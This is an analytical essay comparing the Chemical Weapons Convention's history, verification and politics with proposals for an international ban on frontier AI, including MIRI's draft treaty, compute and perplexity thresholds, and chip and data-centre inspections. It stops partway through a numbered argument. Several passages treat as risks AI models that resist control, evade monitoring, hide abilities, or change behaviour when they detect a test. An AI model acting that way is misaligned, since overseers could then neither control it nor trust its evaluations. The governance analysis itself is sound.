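Harold Brown, a former US defense secretary, and John Deutch, a former CIA director, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2007 that nuclear weapons still protect the United States by deterring attacks, and that an American promise to give them up would not change the mind of any country that wanted its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal* objected that people who invoke deterrence rarely explain whom the weapons deter, and from what. It also argued that China would have more influence over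 North Korea if China itself had disarmed.

In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, Perkovich and Acton (2009) answered the claim that nobody can "disinvent" the bomb by pointing out that nobody can disinvent gas chambers or the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer either, yet governments have banned both. They also doubted that knowledge of how to build the bomb would last, because machinists learn some of it only on the job. If a generation died without training successors, later engineers would have to reinvent those skills.

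They conceded more about crises, accepting that former nuclear powers would probably insist on staying ready to rebuild, at least for a time. A government might then start rebuilding to show its resolve, which could frighten its rival into a race. Other critics have objected to the refrigerator example, arguing that no government would leave plutonium unguarded and that inspectors could notice the guards and fences.

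### Where the argument fails for gas

Iraq's experience after 1991 suggested that civilian industry preserves the skills for making chemical weapons much better than those for making nuclear weapons. If the ability to rebuild were enough to make a ban unstable, the chemical weapons ban should have been among the first to collapse.

The argument that states will rebuild chemical weapons is weakest in assuming that the weapons would give them a decisive advantage. Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915 was a tactical success. But the Allies had gas masks within eight days, and gas was less effective than artillery and machine guns for the rest of the war, as Senator Joseph Biden told colleagues in a 1997 debate printed in the Congressional Record.

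A simple calculation shows how much depends on this advantage. G is the gain from being the only side to rebuild, L is the loss from being the only side without the weapon, and C is the burden of rebuilding, including sanctions and disgrace. The chance that the rival is rebuilding is p. If both sides rebuild, neither gains an advantage and each bears C. Rebuilding is therefore the better choice when (1 − p)G + pL is greater than C. The figures below are invented.

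| Weapon and target | G | L | C | When rebuilding pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive weapon | 100 | 100 | 20 | Always |
| A weapon that a state wants mainly because a rival may have it | 10 | 100 | 20 | When p is above 11% |
| Gas against an army with masks and strong allies | 5 | 5 | 20 | Never |
| Gas against people with no masks and no means of reply | 30 | 0 | 20 | Always, because p is zero |

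Schelling's race can happen only with figures like those in the first two rows. In the second row, governments with no wish to attack may still rebuild out of fear, and good inspections can prevent this by convincing each side that p is low. A government facing a protected army has no reason to rebuild, even if it is certain that its rival is rebuilding. The breakout condition is then only half met, because rebuilding first gives too little advantage. It can give enough against defenceless people, who were the victims of most of the worst attacks in recent decades.

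A country attacked with gas can also reply with something stronger, such as air strikes or, in a few cases, nuclear weapons. After nuclear abolition, a country attacked with nuclear weapons would have nothing stronger to reply with. The stability of the chemical ban may depend partly on weapons it does not cover, which limits what advocates of nuclear abolition can learn from it. Brown's views fit this pattern. According to Biden, he advised in the 1990s that the United States did not need chemical weapons to defeat any enemy, yet a decade later he opposed giving up nuclear ones.

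### Why governments have held back

If gas is of little use against protected troops, we would expect strong armies to lose interest in it and the remaining users to choose victims without masks. The record largely fits. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it on Kurdish villagers in 1988. The history essay *Collections* (2020) notes that Iraq and Syria, the main users since the First World War, did not have first-rate armies, and that Syria's targets were mostly civilians. In April 1997, 16 retired American generals and admirals wrote to President Clinton that they all recognised the "limited military utility" of chemical weapons.

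But gas has sometimes been useful in battle. Saddam Hussein believed it had stopped Iran's mass infantry attacks, according to the Iraq Survey Group. If Ukraine's account is right, a large modern army, Russia's, has also found tear gas useful against soldiers in trenches. Since 1945, dozens of governments have fought opponents who had no gas masks, such as rebels or villagers. Very few used lethal gas, and low military value doesn't explain why.

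If fear of retaliation restrains governments, they should spare enemies who can hit back hard. Hitler's army did not use gas on the battlefield, presumably because the Allies could have replied, but his government murdered millions of defenceless people with it. Iraq gassed Iranians and Kurds, then held back in 1991 against a coalition with three nuclear powers. If governments had feared only retaliation with gas, large chemical attacks between states should have become more common as the United States and Russia destroyed their stocks, but they did not. Assad's forces used sarin in 2017 even though the United States had threatened air strikes over Ghouta four years earlier. Fear of retaliation also cannot explain restraint towards people who cannot retaliate.

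Stigma may explain why the ban has mostly held. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) used the history of how people had talked about and used gas to explain why it, among so many new weapons, came to seem illegitimate. He does not think that death by gas is necessarily worse than death by other weapons, and he acknowledged in *taboo or not taboo 2* (2013) that singling out gas has also made bombs and bullets seem more normal. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he argued that people became used to pictures of civilians killed by bombing but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. People also believed more firmly that nobody should use gas the longer armies went without using it.

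If the stigma against chemical weapons is real, states that use them should deny it, and gas attacks should provoke more outrage than their death tolls explain. Syria and Russia both deny using chemical weapons. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, observed that the Ghouta attack moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties in Syria had not. Support for punishing Syria also grew. In The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on ‘Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons’* (2021), Zanders compared the 2018 vote on naming attackers with the 2021 vote on suspending Syria and found that two states had switched from no to yes and none from yes to no.

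Denial is weak evidence, though, since a government that feared only sanctions would also deny an attack. Reactions also depend on who the victims are. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, describes the norm as conditional because attackers of civilians outside the West often go unpunished. In 1988 the US Senate passed sanctions against Iraq the day after senators introduced them, but the Reagan administration, which still hoped to work with Saddam, had the bill blocked. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* adds that the norm survived the Syrian war, even though the attacks confirmed that gas is useful for terror and control.

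Inspection cannot be the main reason for restraint, because much of it came before inspections began. Armies in Europe fought the Second World War without gas, although nobody was inspecting their factories. The hidden stocks in Albania, Libya and Syria came to light through officials and new governments, not through routine factory visits. Inspection has probably done more to reassure honest governments. The United States and Russia could watch each other's stocks shrink, and the neighbours of a country with a large chemical industry have some evidence that the industry is peaceful.

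The chemical industry's interest in open trade explains membership in the convention better than it explains behaviour in war. If that interest sustains the ban, we would expect exporting countries to join and their companies to press them to comply. Most did join, and American manufacturers lobbied hard for ratification. But Israel exports many chemicals and has stayed out, and trade gives no reason for restraint to a government that is already under sanctions and fighting to survive.

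The leading armies seem to have lost interest in gas mainly because soldiers had masks and other weapons were stronger. Stigma is the best available explanation for why many governments that could have gassed defenceless people did not, though it is also the hardest to test. All these restraints were weak in Syria after 2013, where the victims had no masks, the government had a powerful protector and little trade to lose, and inspectors could not move freely.

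### What makes a dual-use ban possible to check

A government willing to give up a weapon may still refuse a treaty it cannot verify. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied why this happens with some dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) but not others. They examined 24 technologies that armies have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and compared them on two properties.

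The first property, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. When the two look alike, a treaty needs closer monitoring. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When its use is widespread, inspectors checking one weapon may also learn secrets about many others. Governments therefore have to find a level of inspection that reveals enough to detect cheating without exposing too much other information.

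| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Inspections have to be limited: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Governments need close inspections and can tolerate them: nuclear and chemical technology | A "dead zone" where agreements usually fail: drones, cyber weapons |

Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites, so the two governments could agree on limits without inspectors.

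Chemical weapons are hard to place in the table. They are difficult to distinguish from ordinary industry because their ingredients and equipment are similar. Armies gave them to specialised units for narrow tasks, but civilian chemistry is part of almost every industry. Vaynman and Volpe group them with nuclear technology because their military role was narrow. An inspector at a dye factory learns very little about the host's tanks or submarines, so governments could accept inspections. The main risk was to trade secrets, and companies pressed for rules to protect them. The Geneva Protocol also fits the theory, since it banned only battlefield use, which is the easiest part to observe.

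The theory explains the form of the convention's inspections well. It is less convincing on why the ban exists, because gas's narrow military role may be partly a result of armies losing interest in it. In 1918 gas was a standard weapon on the Western Front, and all the main armies fired it in large quantities. To isolate the effect of technology, Vaynman and Volpe set aside how much governments want a weapon, but for gas that demand may matter more.

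### A weapon that states no longer wanted

A sceptic could still doubt that the treaty achieved much. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) argues that the convention came when chemical weapons no longer had much value for the major powers, because nuclear weapons had made them redundant. If governments give up only weapons they no longer want, the ban's success reflects low demand and is little evidence that a ban would work for a weapon they do want.

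American policy supports this view. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the old stockpile in the 1980s, years before the treaty, and the generals thought they could manage without those weapons. The comparison with nuclear weapons also supports it, since a treaty banning them has been in force since 2021 and no country that has them has joined.

But the main possessors had not yet given up their chemical weapons. The United States was making new binary shells as late as 1990, and in 1991 Bush tied the destruction of the last part of the American stockpile to the convention's entry into force. Eight states eventually declared a total of more than 70,000 tonnes. This is a fair reply, though not a decisive one. Destroying the weapons cost tens of billions of dollars, so states may have kept some of them to avoid the expense.

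States with dangerous neighbours are a better test. Most observers believe the unnamed possessor was South Korea. If so, South Korea destroyed its weapons by 2008 even though North Korea remained outside the convention and probably kept a large stock. Schelling's reasoning would predict the opposite, but South Korea had a nuclear-armed ally in the United States. India gave up its stockpile despite its rivalry with Pakistan, but by then it had nuclear weapons of its own. These cases suggest a narrower version of the sceptic's claim, that states will give up a weapon that is still of some use to them if they have a good substitute.

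Libya and Syria are the clearest examples of governments that joined the Convention even though they wanted chemical weapons. A ban can therefore remove most of an arsenal even when the government wants the weapons, but in these cases it took threats as well as a treaty, and both governments kept some of their weapons.

The convention has also made it harder for members to return to chemical weapons. A member that wanted an arsenal today would have to replace specialised plants that inspectors watched it demolish, and train officers who have never planned a gas attack. It would also have to deceive inspectors or openly leave the treaty. Members may withdraw on 90 days' notice, and none has. Russia has fought a long trench war since 2022, in conditions much like those that first made gas attractive, and has not openly returned to chemical warfare. The United States accuses it of using tear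 gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Even if that is true, Russia has not claimed a right to use such weapons.

Low demand may be partly a result of the ban. An army that has not trained with a weapon for 30 years will probably see less use for it, and its officers will put their money and careers into other things. Demand had fallen before 1993, as the sceptic says, but it might have recovered if governments had kept their stockpiles and gas units.

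### What senators expected in 1997

The US Senate debated many of these points before the evidence was available. The White House had withdrawn the convention in September 1996 because it lacked the necessary 67 votes. When the debate resumed on 23 April 1997, Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, summed up the opponents' case: "It is not global, it is not verifiable, and it will not work." Four former defense secretaries agreed with him. Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, and the Republican Richard Lugar led the supporters.

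The two sides disagreed less about what verification could detect than about how much it needed to detect. Senator Jon Kyl (Congressional Record, 1997) quoted a 1993 intelligence estimate that called the American ability to monitor compliance "severely limited". A determined government could hide a small programme by using the delays and managed access the rules allow. Lugar agreed that a dedicated cheat might escape detection, but he and the retired generals cared more about stocks large enough to threaten an army, which they thought inspections would make harder and costlier to hide.

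Kyl also doubted that the United States would learn much, because inspectors would come from other countries and keep their findings confidential. Biden answered that American intelligence agencies had to monitor foreign programmes anyway, and quoted the acting CIA director, George Tenet, who thought this would be harder without the convention. An inspection can burden an honest company and still miss a cheat, so critics could consistently call the inspections both too intrusive and too weak, although Lugar found this odd.

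The predictions can now be compared with events.

| Prediction | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous states will stay outside | Helms and Kyl | Kyl named nine suspected possessors as outsiders. Six are now members. North Korea, Egypt and Taiwan are not |
| Some members will cheat, and inspectors will miss small programmes | Kyl | Libya and Syria hid weapons, which came to light after their governments fell |
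| Governments will overlook violations for diplomatic reasons | Kyl | No member had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, but members did suspend Syria |
| Trade and assistance under the treaty will spread chemical weapons | Helms, citing Dick Cheney | No member is publicly known to have built an arsenal this way |
| The treaty will not stop terrorists | Kyl | The Islamic State group used mustard gas |
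| American ratification will press Russia to follow | Lugar | Russia ratified that November and destroyed its declared stock by 2017 |
| The treaty will make it easier to win support for force against violators | Biden | Britain and France joined the strikes on Syria in 2018, but Russia opposed them |

Opponents were largely right about small hidden programmes and about governments' reluctance to confront one another. Helms also warned that Russia was developing new agents to get round the treaty, and he seems to have been right if Britain's account of the Salisbury poisoning is correct. Opponents were too pessimistic about membership, but supporters were only partly right about why countries would join. Biden expected isolation and trade penalties to put pressure on outsiders, whereas Iraq joined after an invasion and Syria under threat of air strikes. Helms also complained, according to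 The Spokesman-Review, that the treaty would not protect the 37,000 American troops in South Korea from the North, and that objection is still valid.

The Senate weakened the inspections. Biden and Helms had agreed on 28 conditions, including one that forbids inspectors to send samples from American companies to foreign laboratories and another that requires a search warrant when an owner refuses entry. Kyl warned that less scrupulous governments would use similar constitutional protections as an excuse to keep inspectors out. On 24 April the Senate removed five further conditions that Biden thought would kill the treaty, and approved ratification by 74 votes to 26, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* (1997).

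Biden's best argument came from Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, who had described the treaty as about other people's weapons. The United States was going to destroy most of its own anyway. Russia's commitment was much less certain, and Kyl pointed out that Russia was already failing to carry out an earlier agreement with Washington to destroy its stocks. Russia might have destroyed its stockpile without the convention, because it had Western money and wanted to get rid of ageing munitions. But the convention gave it a deadline and put inspectors in its plants during the destruction.

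## Deciding what a similar ban on frontier AI would prohibit and inspect

The senators who debated the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 disagreed about whether anyone could enforce it, but they knew which weapons it covered. Governments that wanted a similar ban on frontier AI would first have to decide what to prohibit. They could forbid a purpose, a level of capability, or an amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Their choice would determine what companies had to declare and what inspectors looked for.

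The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, has written a full draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. They explain each article and list precedents, several from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and they describe their numbers as best guesses.

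### Purpose, capability or compute

The convention's general purpose criterion, which makes a toxic chemical a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, would work fairly well against deliberate misuse of AI. If a company trained a model to help customers plan poisonings, its purpose would be unlawful, and inspectors could find evidence of that purpose in the training data and advertising.

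A purpose test would miss the danger that most worries MIRI, which is that a developer with entirely peaceful aims could accidentally make a model that pursues its own goals and resists control. The chemical industry doesn't have an equivalent problem, because a dye factory does not make nerve agent by accident. But a company might train a general assistant to write software and answer medical questions and end up with a dangerous system. Training determines a model's behaviour by setting its weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of learned numbers, and nobody can say with certainty how the model will act in a new situation.

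The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so under the draft any AI development that breaks its limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The convention similarly lets an accuser argue from the amount of a chemical without proving what its owner intended, but the AI rule would also apply to a developer who intended no harm.

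The draft by Scher and colleagues limits training compute. They would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before someone trains it. A company could break a capability limit without knowing it, and governments would then have to control how people used the finished model as well as how companies trained new ones.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
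|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Forbidden, with the same exceptions |

Compute is easy to define and count. The draft specifies how to count operations in different number formats, so that a company can't shrink its total by changing format. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

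But the same amount of compute produces a better model every year. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations would match one of 10^24 after a little over four years, because 3^4.2 is about 100. A small company could then take a week to train a model as capable as those the treaty originally banned, without telling anyone.

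Recent models show how hard it is to choose the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, and many far less (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's figures). A ban set at 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of them, including models that advanced the frontier. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, and some models near the state of the art in August 2025 already exceeded it, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24.

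The draft addresses this problem in two ways. First, the head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, and the change would last longer only if the United States and China both agreed. The chemical convention's schedules went unchanged for their first 23 years. Second, the draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient. This goes well beyond the chemical convention, which encourages the peaceful exchange of chemical knowledge. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a limit on compute would fail without such restrictions.

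### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure somewhere between compute and capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly make use of that intelligence.

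A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its loss over N tokens is:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. Both perplexity and loss fall as prediction improves. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

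Pachocki published OpenAI's scores back to GPT-3.5, its 2022 model, although they would help competitors. He expected new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reached about 0.68–0.70, but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

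On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader version of the idea, in which laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and require adequate safeguards before each increase in ability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using Pachocki's measure. Their proposal is closer to conditional permission than to a ban. The chemical convention never allows a member to make sarin for its army, however good its safeguards. MIRI's halt would also end one day, but only after years of evidence that researchers could control more capable systems.

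Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in algorithms and data as well as in hardware. It also shows how quickly a limit could become urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Log-perplexity would take about 11 months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but less than seven weeks at the newer one, which is less time than diplomats usually need to reach an agreement.

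The acceleration might be partly due to how it was measured. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord questioned the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this explanation but thought it possible.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published the company's own curve. He wants to prevent AI from improving its own successors without human oversight. He finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But he sees three weaknesses in using loss as a limit. Another Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them in detail.

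The first problem is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz noticed the same problem in OpenAI's curve, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite almost three years of progress between them.

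Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their losses. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 120 on the same page. If one divides the page into 120 tokens and the other into 180, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67, and the second seems much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had used in training.

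The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a badly chosen limit could make AI more dangerous.

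He also suggested tracking a model's overall capability at the end of training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual danger but harder to measure. A model that is good at evading monitoring might also hide that ability, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

Similarly, the chemical negotiators spent years on grades of toxicity and then left them out of the definition. Loss and compute seem better suited to deciding what must be declared and inspected, which is how the convention uses its schedules. A purpose test could still cover deliberate misuse. Neither approach settles the central problem, which is how to define a dangerous model that its developer built for a lawful purpose. Any numerical limit would also be partly arbitrary. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked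 of OpenAI's curve that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

### Declaring chips, data centres, training runs and models

A new member of the chemical convention has 30 days to declare its weapons and plants. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that much computing power. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move.

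Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into larger buildings and use them remotely, so that inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

AI chips should be easier to track than chemicals because a chip can carry a serial number from the factory to the scrapyard, while one tonne of an industrial chemical looks like any other. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention made declarations that did not match for most of the large transfers they reported for 2023. A few companies also dominate the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, ASML, a Dutch firm, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory AI chips need. They would place inspections at these points in the supply chain,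 although China is building its own.

A company would have to hand over its plans before starting a training run of more than 10^22 operations, estimate how much compute the run would use, and give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data. A chemical plant in the convention's lowest tier does not have to list its products, so the AI declaration would reveal much more, including methods that may give a company its lead over its rivals.

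Existing models would be harder to list. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and many developers had published their weights for anyone to download. Companies keep other models internal. 机器之心 reported that the curve Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A treaty that required companies to declare only the models they sold would not have covered any of the three, and outsiders learned how strong they were because Anthropic chose to publish its figures.

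### What destruction could mean

Chemical weapons inspectors could watch a rocket full of nerve agent go into a destruction plant and count what was left. But a company can copy a model's weights like any other file, and a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even after watching engineers wipe every known copy, inspectors would have no way to tell whether somebody had kept another.

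The chemical convention has this problem too. Gaddafi's government hid mustard-gas shells while inspectors were destroying its declared stock. But Libya had to build those shells in advance, guard them and keep them usable, whereas one engineer could copy a model's weights in an afternoon, and the copy would not decay. "Verified zero" for weights would therefore mean only that companies had deleted the copies they declared.

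Deletion is pointless for models whose weights are already public. The MIRI draft accepts that people will go on using them. Its lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

A hidden copy still needs chips to run, and chips are physical objects that governments can destroy. Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell its parts without permission. These rules are the draft's closest parallel to the convention's treatment of munitions.

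Governments could go further and destroy all AI chips and the factories that make them, which would make rebuilding take much longer. Scher and colleagues considered this but did not think the extra time was clearly worth giving up the benefits of existing AI. They propose keeping the chips and monitoring them, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention left the ordinary chemical industry in place.

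A middle course would be to convert data centres, much as some chemical weapons plants were converted. With 2025 methods, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. A data centre with slow connections could therefore answer users' questions but would struggle to train a new frontier model. However, replacing network cables is probably much quicker than rebuilding a demolished production line, so a converted data centre would need closer monitoring than a converted chemical plant. Better methods for training over slow connections could also make the conversion useless, and the draft would restrict research into them.

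### What inspectors could check

No single check would be enough. Scher and colleagues combine several verification methods in their draft, and they cite a 2025 report by Baker and co-authors that describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI.

| Check | What it could detect | How ready it is | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Missing or undeclared chips | Uses familiar methods, though on a new scale | Customers, suppliers, the size of military computing |
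| Power and site monitoring | Hidden data centres, unexpected activity | Probably works for very large sites, doubtful for small ones | The location and working pattern of sensitive sites |
| Workload checks | Forbidden training disguised as ordinary use | Mostly at the research stage | Code, users' data, military work |
| Access for evaluators | Dangerous abilities in a finished or partly trained model | Possible now, but cannot prove that an ability is absent | Weights, training methods, known weaknesses |
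| Staff interviews | Hidden projects and forbidden research | Familiar from other inspections | Trade secrets, the identity of informants |

Chip accounting works like the mass balance that inspectors calculate at a chemical plant. If a manufacturer's records show that it sold 10,000 H100s in a country, but the country's register contains only 9,600, the government would have to explain what happened to the other 400. They might be in 25 clusters of 16, which are small enough that nobody has to declare them. A cluster of 16 would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. If someone had connected all 400 chips in one building, they could do it in about a month, assuming each chip worked as efficiently as in the smaller cluster.

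A building with 400 chips would be difficult to find, yet its operators could carry out a forbidden training run before the next quarterly update of the register. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Verification would therefore have to combine power and satellite monitoring with sales records, police investigations and tips from employees.

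Inspectors at a declared site would know where the chips were but would still have to find out what they were being used for. They could measure electricity use, heat and network traffic from outside the machines. The operator could also declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. Rerunning jobs would be a stronger test than reading a factory's production log, but whoever did it would need the code and data.

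Security features built into the chips might eventually do much of this automatically, and could switch off chips whose use nobody could verify. The draft relies on a 2024 estimate that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions available within months. It reports no known significant progress as of late 2025. In the meantime, it calls for inspectors and tamper-proof cameras on site, and any chips that inspectors could not check would have to stay off.

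Such a system would be more like the convention's inspections of destruction plants, where inspectors stayed throughout the work, than its one-day visits to dye factories. It would also resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of nuclear sites, which uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. The agency has shown that continuous monitoring is practical. But a seal that can show whether anyone has opened a container of uranium would reveal less about how a computer is used, because a sealed computer can still run almost any program.

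Checking inference may be harder still. The draft argues that it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research into better AI. In August 2025 it treated this difficulty as tolerable because existing models did not seem able to speed up such research by much. Kaplan's request that companies track this effect suggests that the assumption may not hold for long, if it still does.

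Evaluators could test a model during or after training. For runs between the draft's two main thresholds, companies would have to provide copies of the partly trained model on request, and the technical body could pause the run if it found worrying abilities. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the evaluators asked the wrong questions. Sarin does not change its behaviour when it is tested, but a model might if it detected the test. The evaluators would also have to protect the weights from theft, because anyone who copied them would have the model.

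Interviews could help inspectors find work that leaves little trace in a data centre. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could speak to a useful share of them and offer whistleblowers protection. Former employees helped the OPCW question Syria's declaration, but most of what they knew came out only after Assad fell. A government running a secret AI project could also threaten its researchers, and an interview about forbidden research might reveal lawful research that a company wanted to keep confidential.

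Governments may object to these checks more strongly than chemical companies objected to theirs. Vaynman and Volpe argue that agreements to limit dual-use technology usually fail when its military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread. AI increasingly fits both conditions, and an inspector who examined a defence ministry's computers might learn a great deal about military work unrelated to AI. The MIRI draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. This would make the treaty easier to accept, but it would also give a government that wanted to cheat good reason to put its secret project in a military data centre.

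### What the AI drafts borrow from the convention

Proposals for AI treaties have used the convention as a precedent for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of a worldwide moratorium, took principles from both the convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also drew on the convention.

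The MIRI draft borrows more specific parts of the convention. It cites the declaration and inspection of chemical weapons plants as a precedent for registering chip clusters, and the bans on transfer as a precedent for controlling chip sales. It also cites the American law that applied the convention to private companies. It sensibly warns that precedents show such measures are politically possible, but not that they would work for AI.

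The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on the convention's, but they may lack the most useful feature of the original, which is that the accused government cannot veto an inspection. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, and the accused government has no vote. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections, and it needs consensus for any decision to act. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so if the consensus rule applied to inspections of those two countries, either could block a visit to its own data centres. The draft relies partly on each country's own intelligence services to make up for this.

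The table sets the convention's main steps beside their closest AI counterparts.

| Convention step | AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes | Ban superintelligence, and presume that unauthorised training above a limit is aimed at it | An agreed test for a dangerous model that its developer built for lawful reasons |
| Use schedules to decide what to watch | Thresholds for training compute, perplexity or tested abilities | A measure that covers all stages of training, resists cheating and keeps up with better methods |
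| Declare weapons, plants and some chemicals | Declare chips, data centres, large training runs and models | A shared international register, and a way to find models that companies keep to themselves |
| Destroy the weapons | Delete weights or destroy chips | Proof that no copy of the weights survives |
| Demolish or convert the weapons plants | Limit data centres to running approved models | A conversion that is slow and difficult to reverse |
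| Inspect industry at intervals | Monitor large data centres continuously | Proven workload checks that protect commercial and military secrets |
| Compare import and export records | Track chips by serial number from the factory onwards | Reliable control of small lots and of new supply chains |
| Inspect any suspected site at short notice | Challenge inspections of data centres and laboratories | A rule that stops the most powerful members from blocking inspections of themselves |

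## Judging whether a ban on frontier AI would hold

Negotiators could fill every gap in that table and still produce a ban that governments break. A treaty lasts only while its members expect to gain more by keeping it than by cheating. People who hold up the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model think this could be true of frontier AI too, and their argument has four steps:

1. The chemical ban has held although many of its members could make the weapons again.
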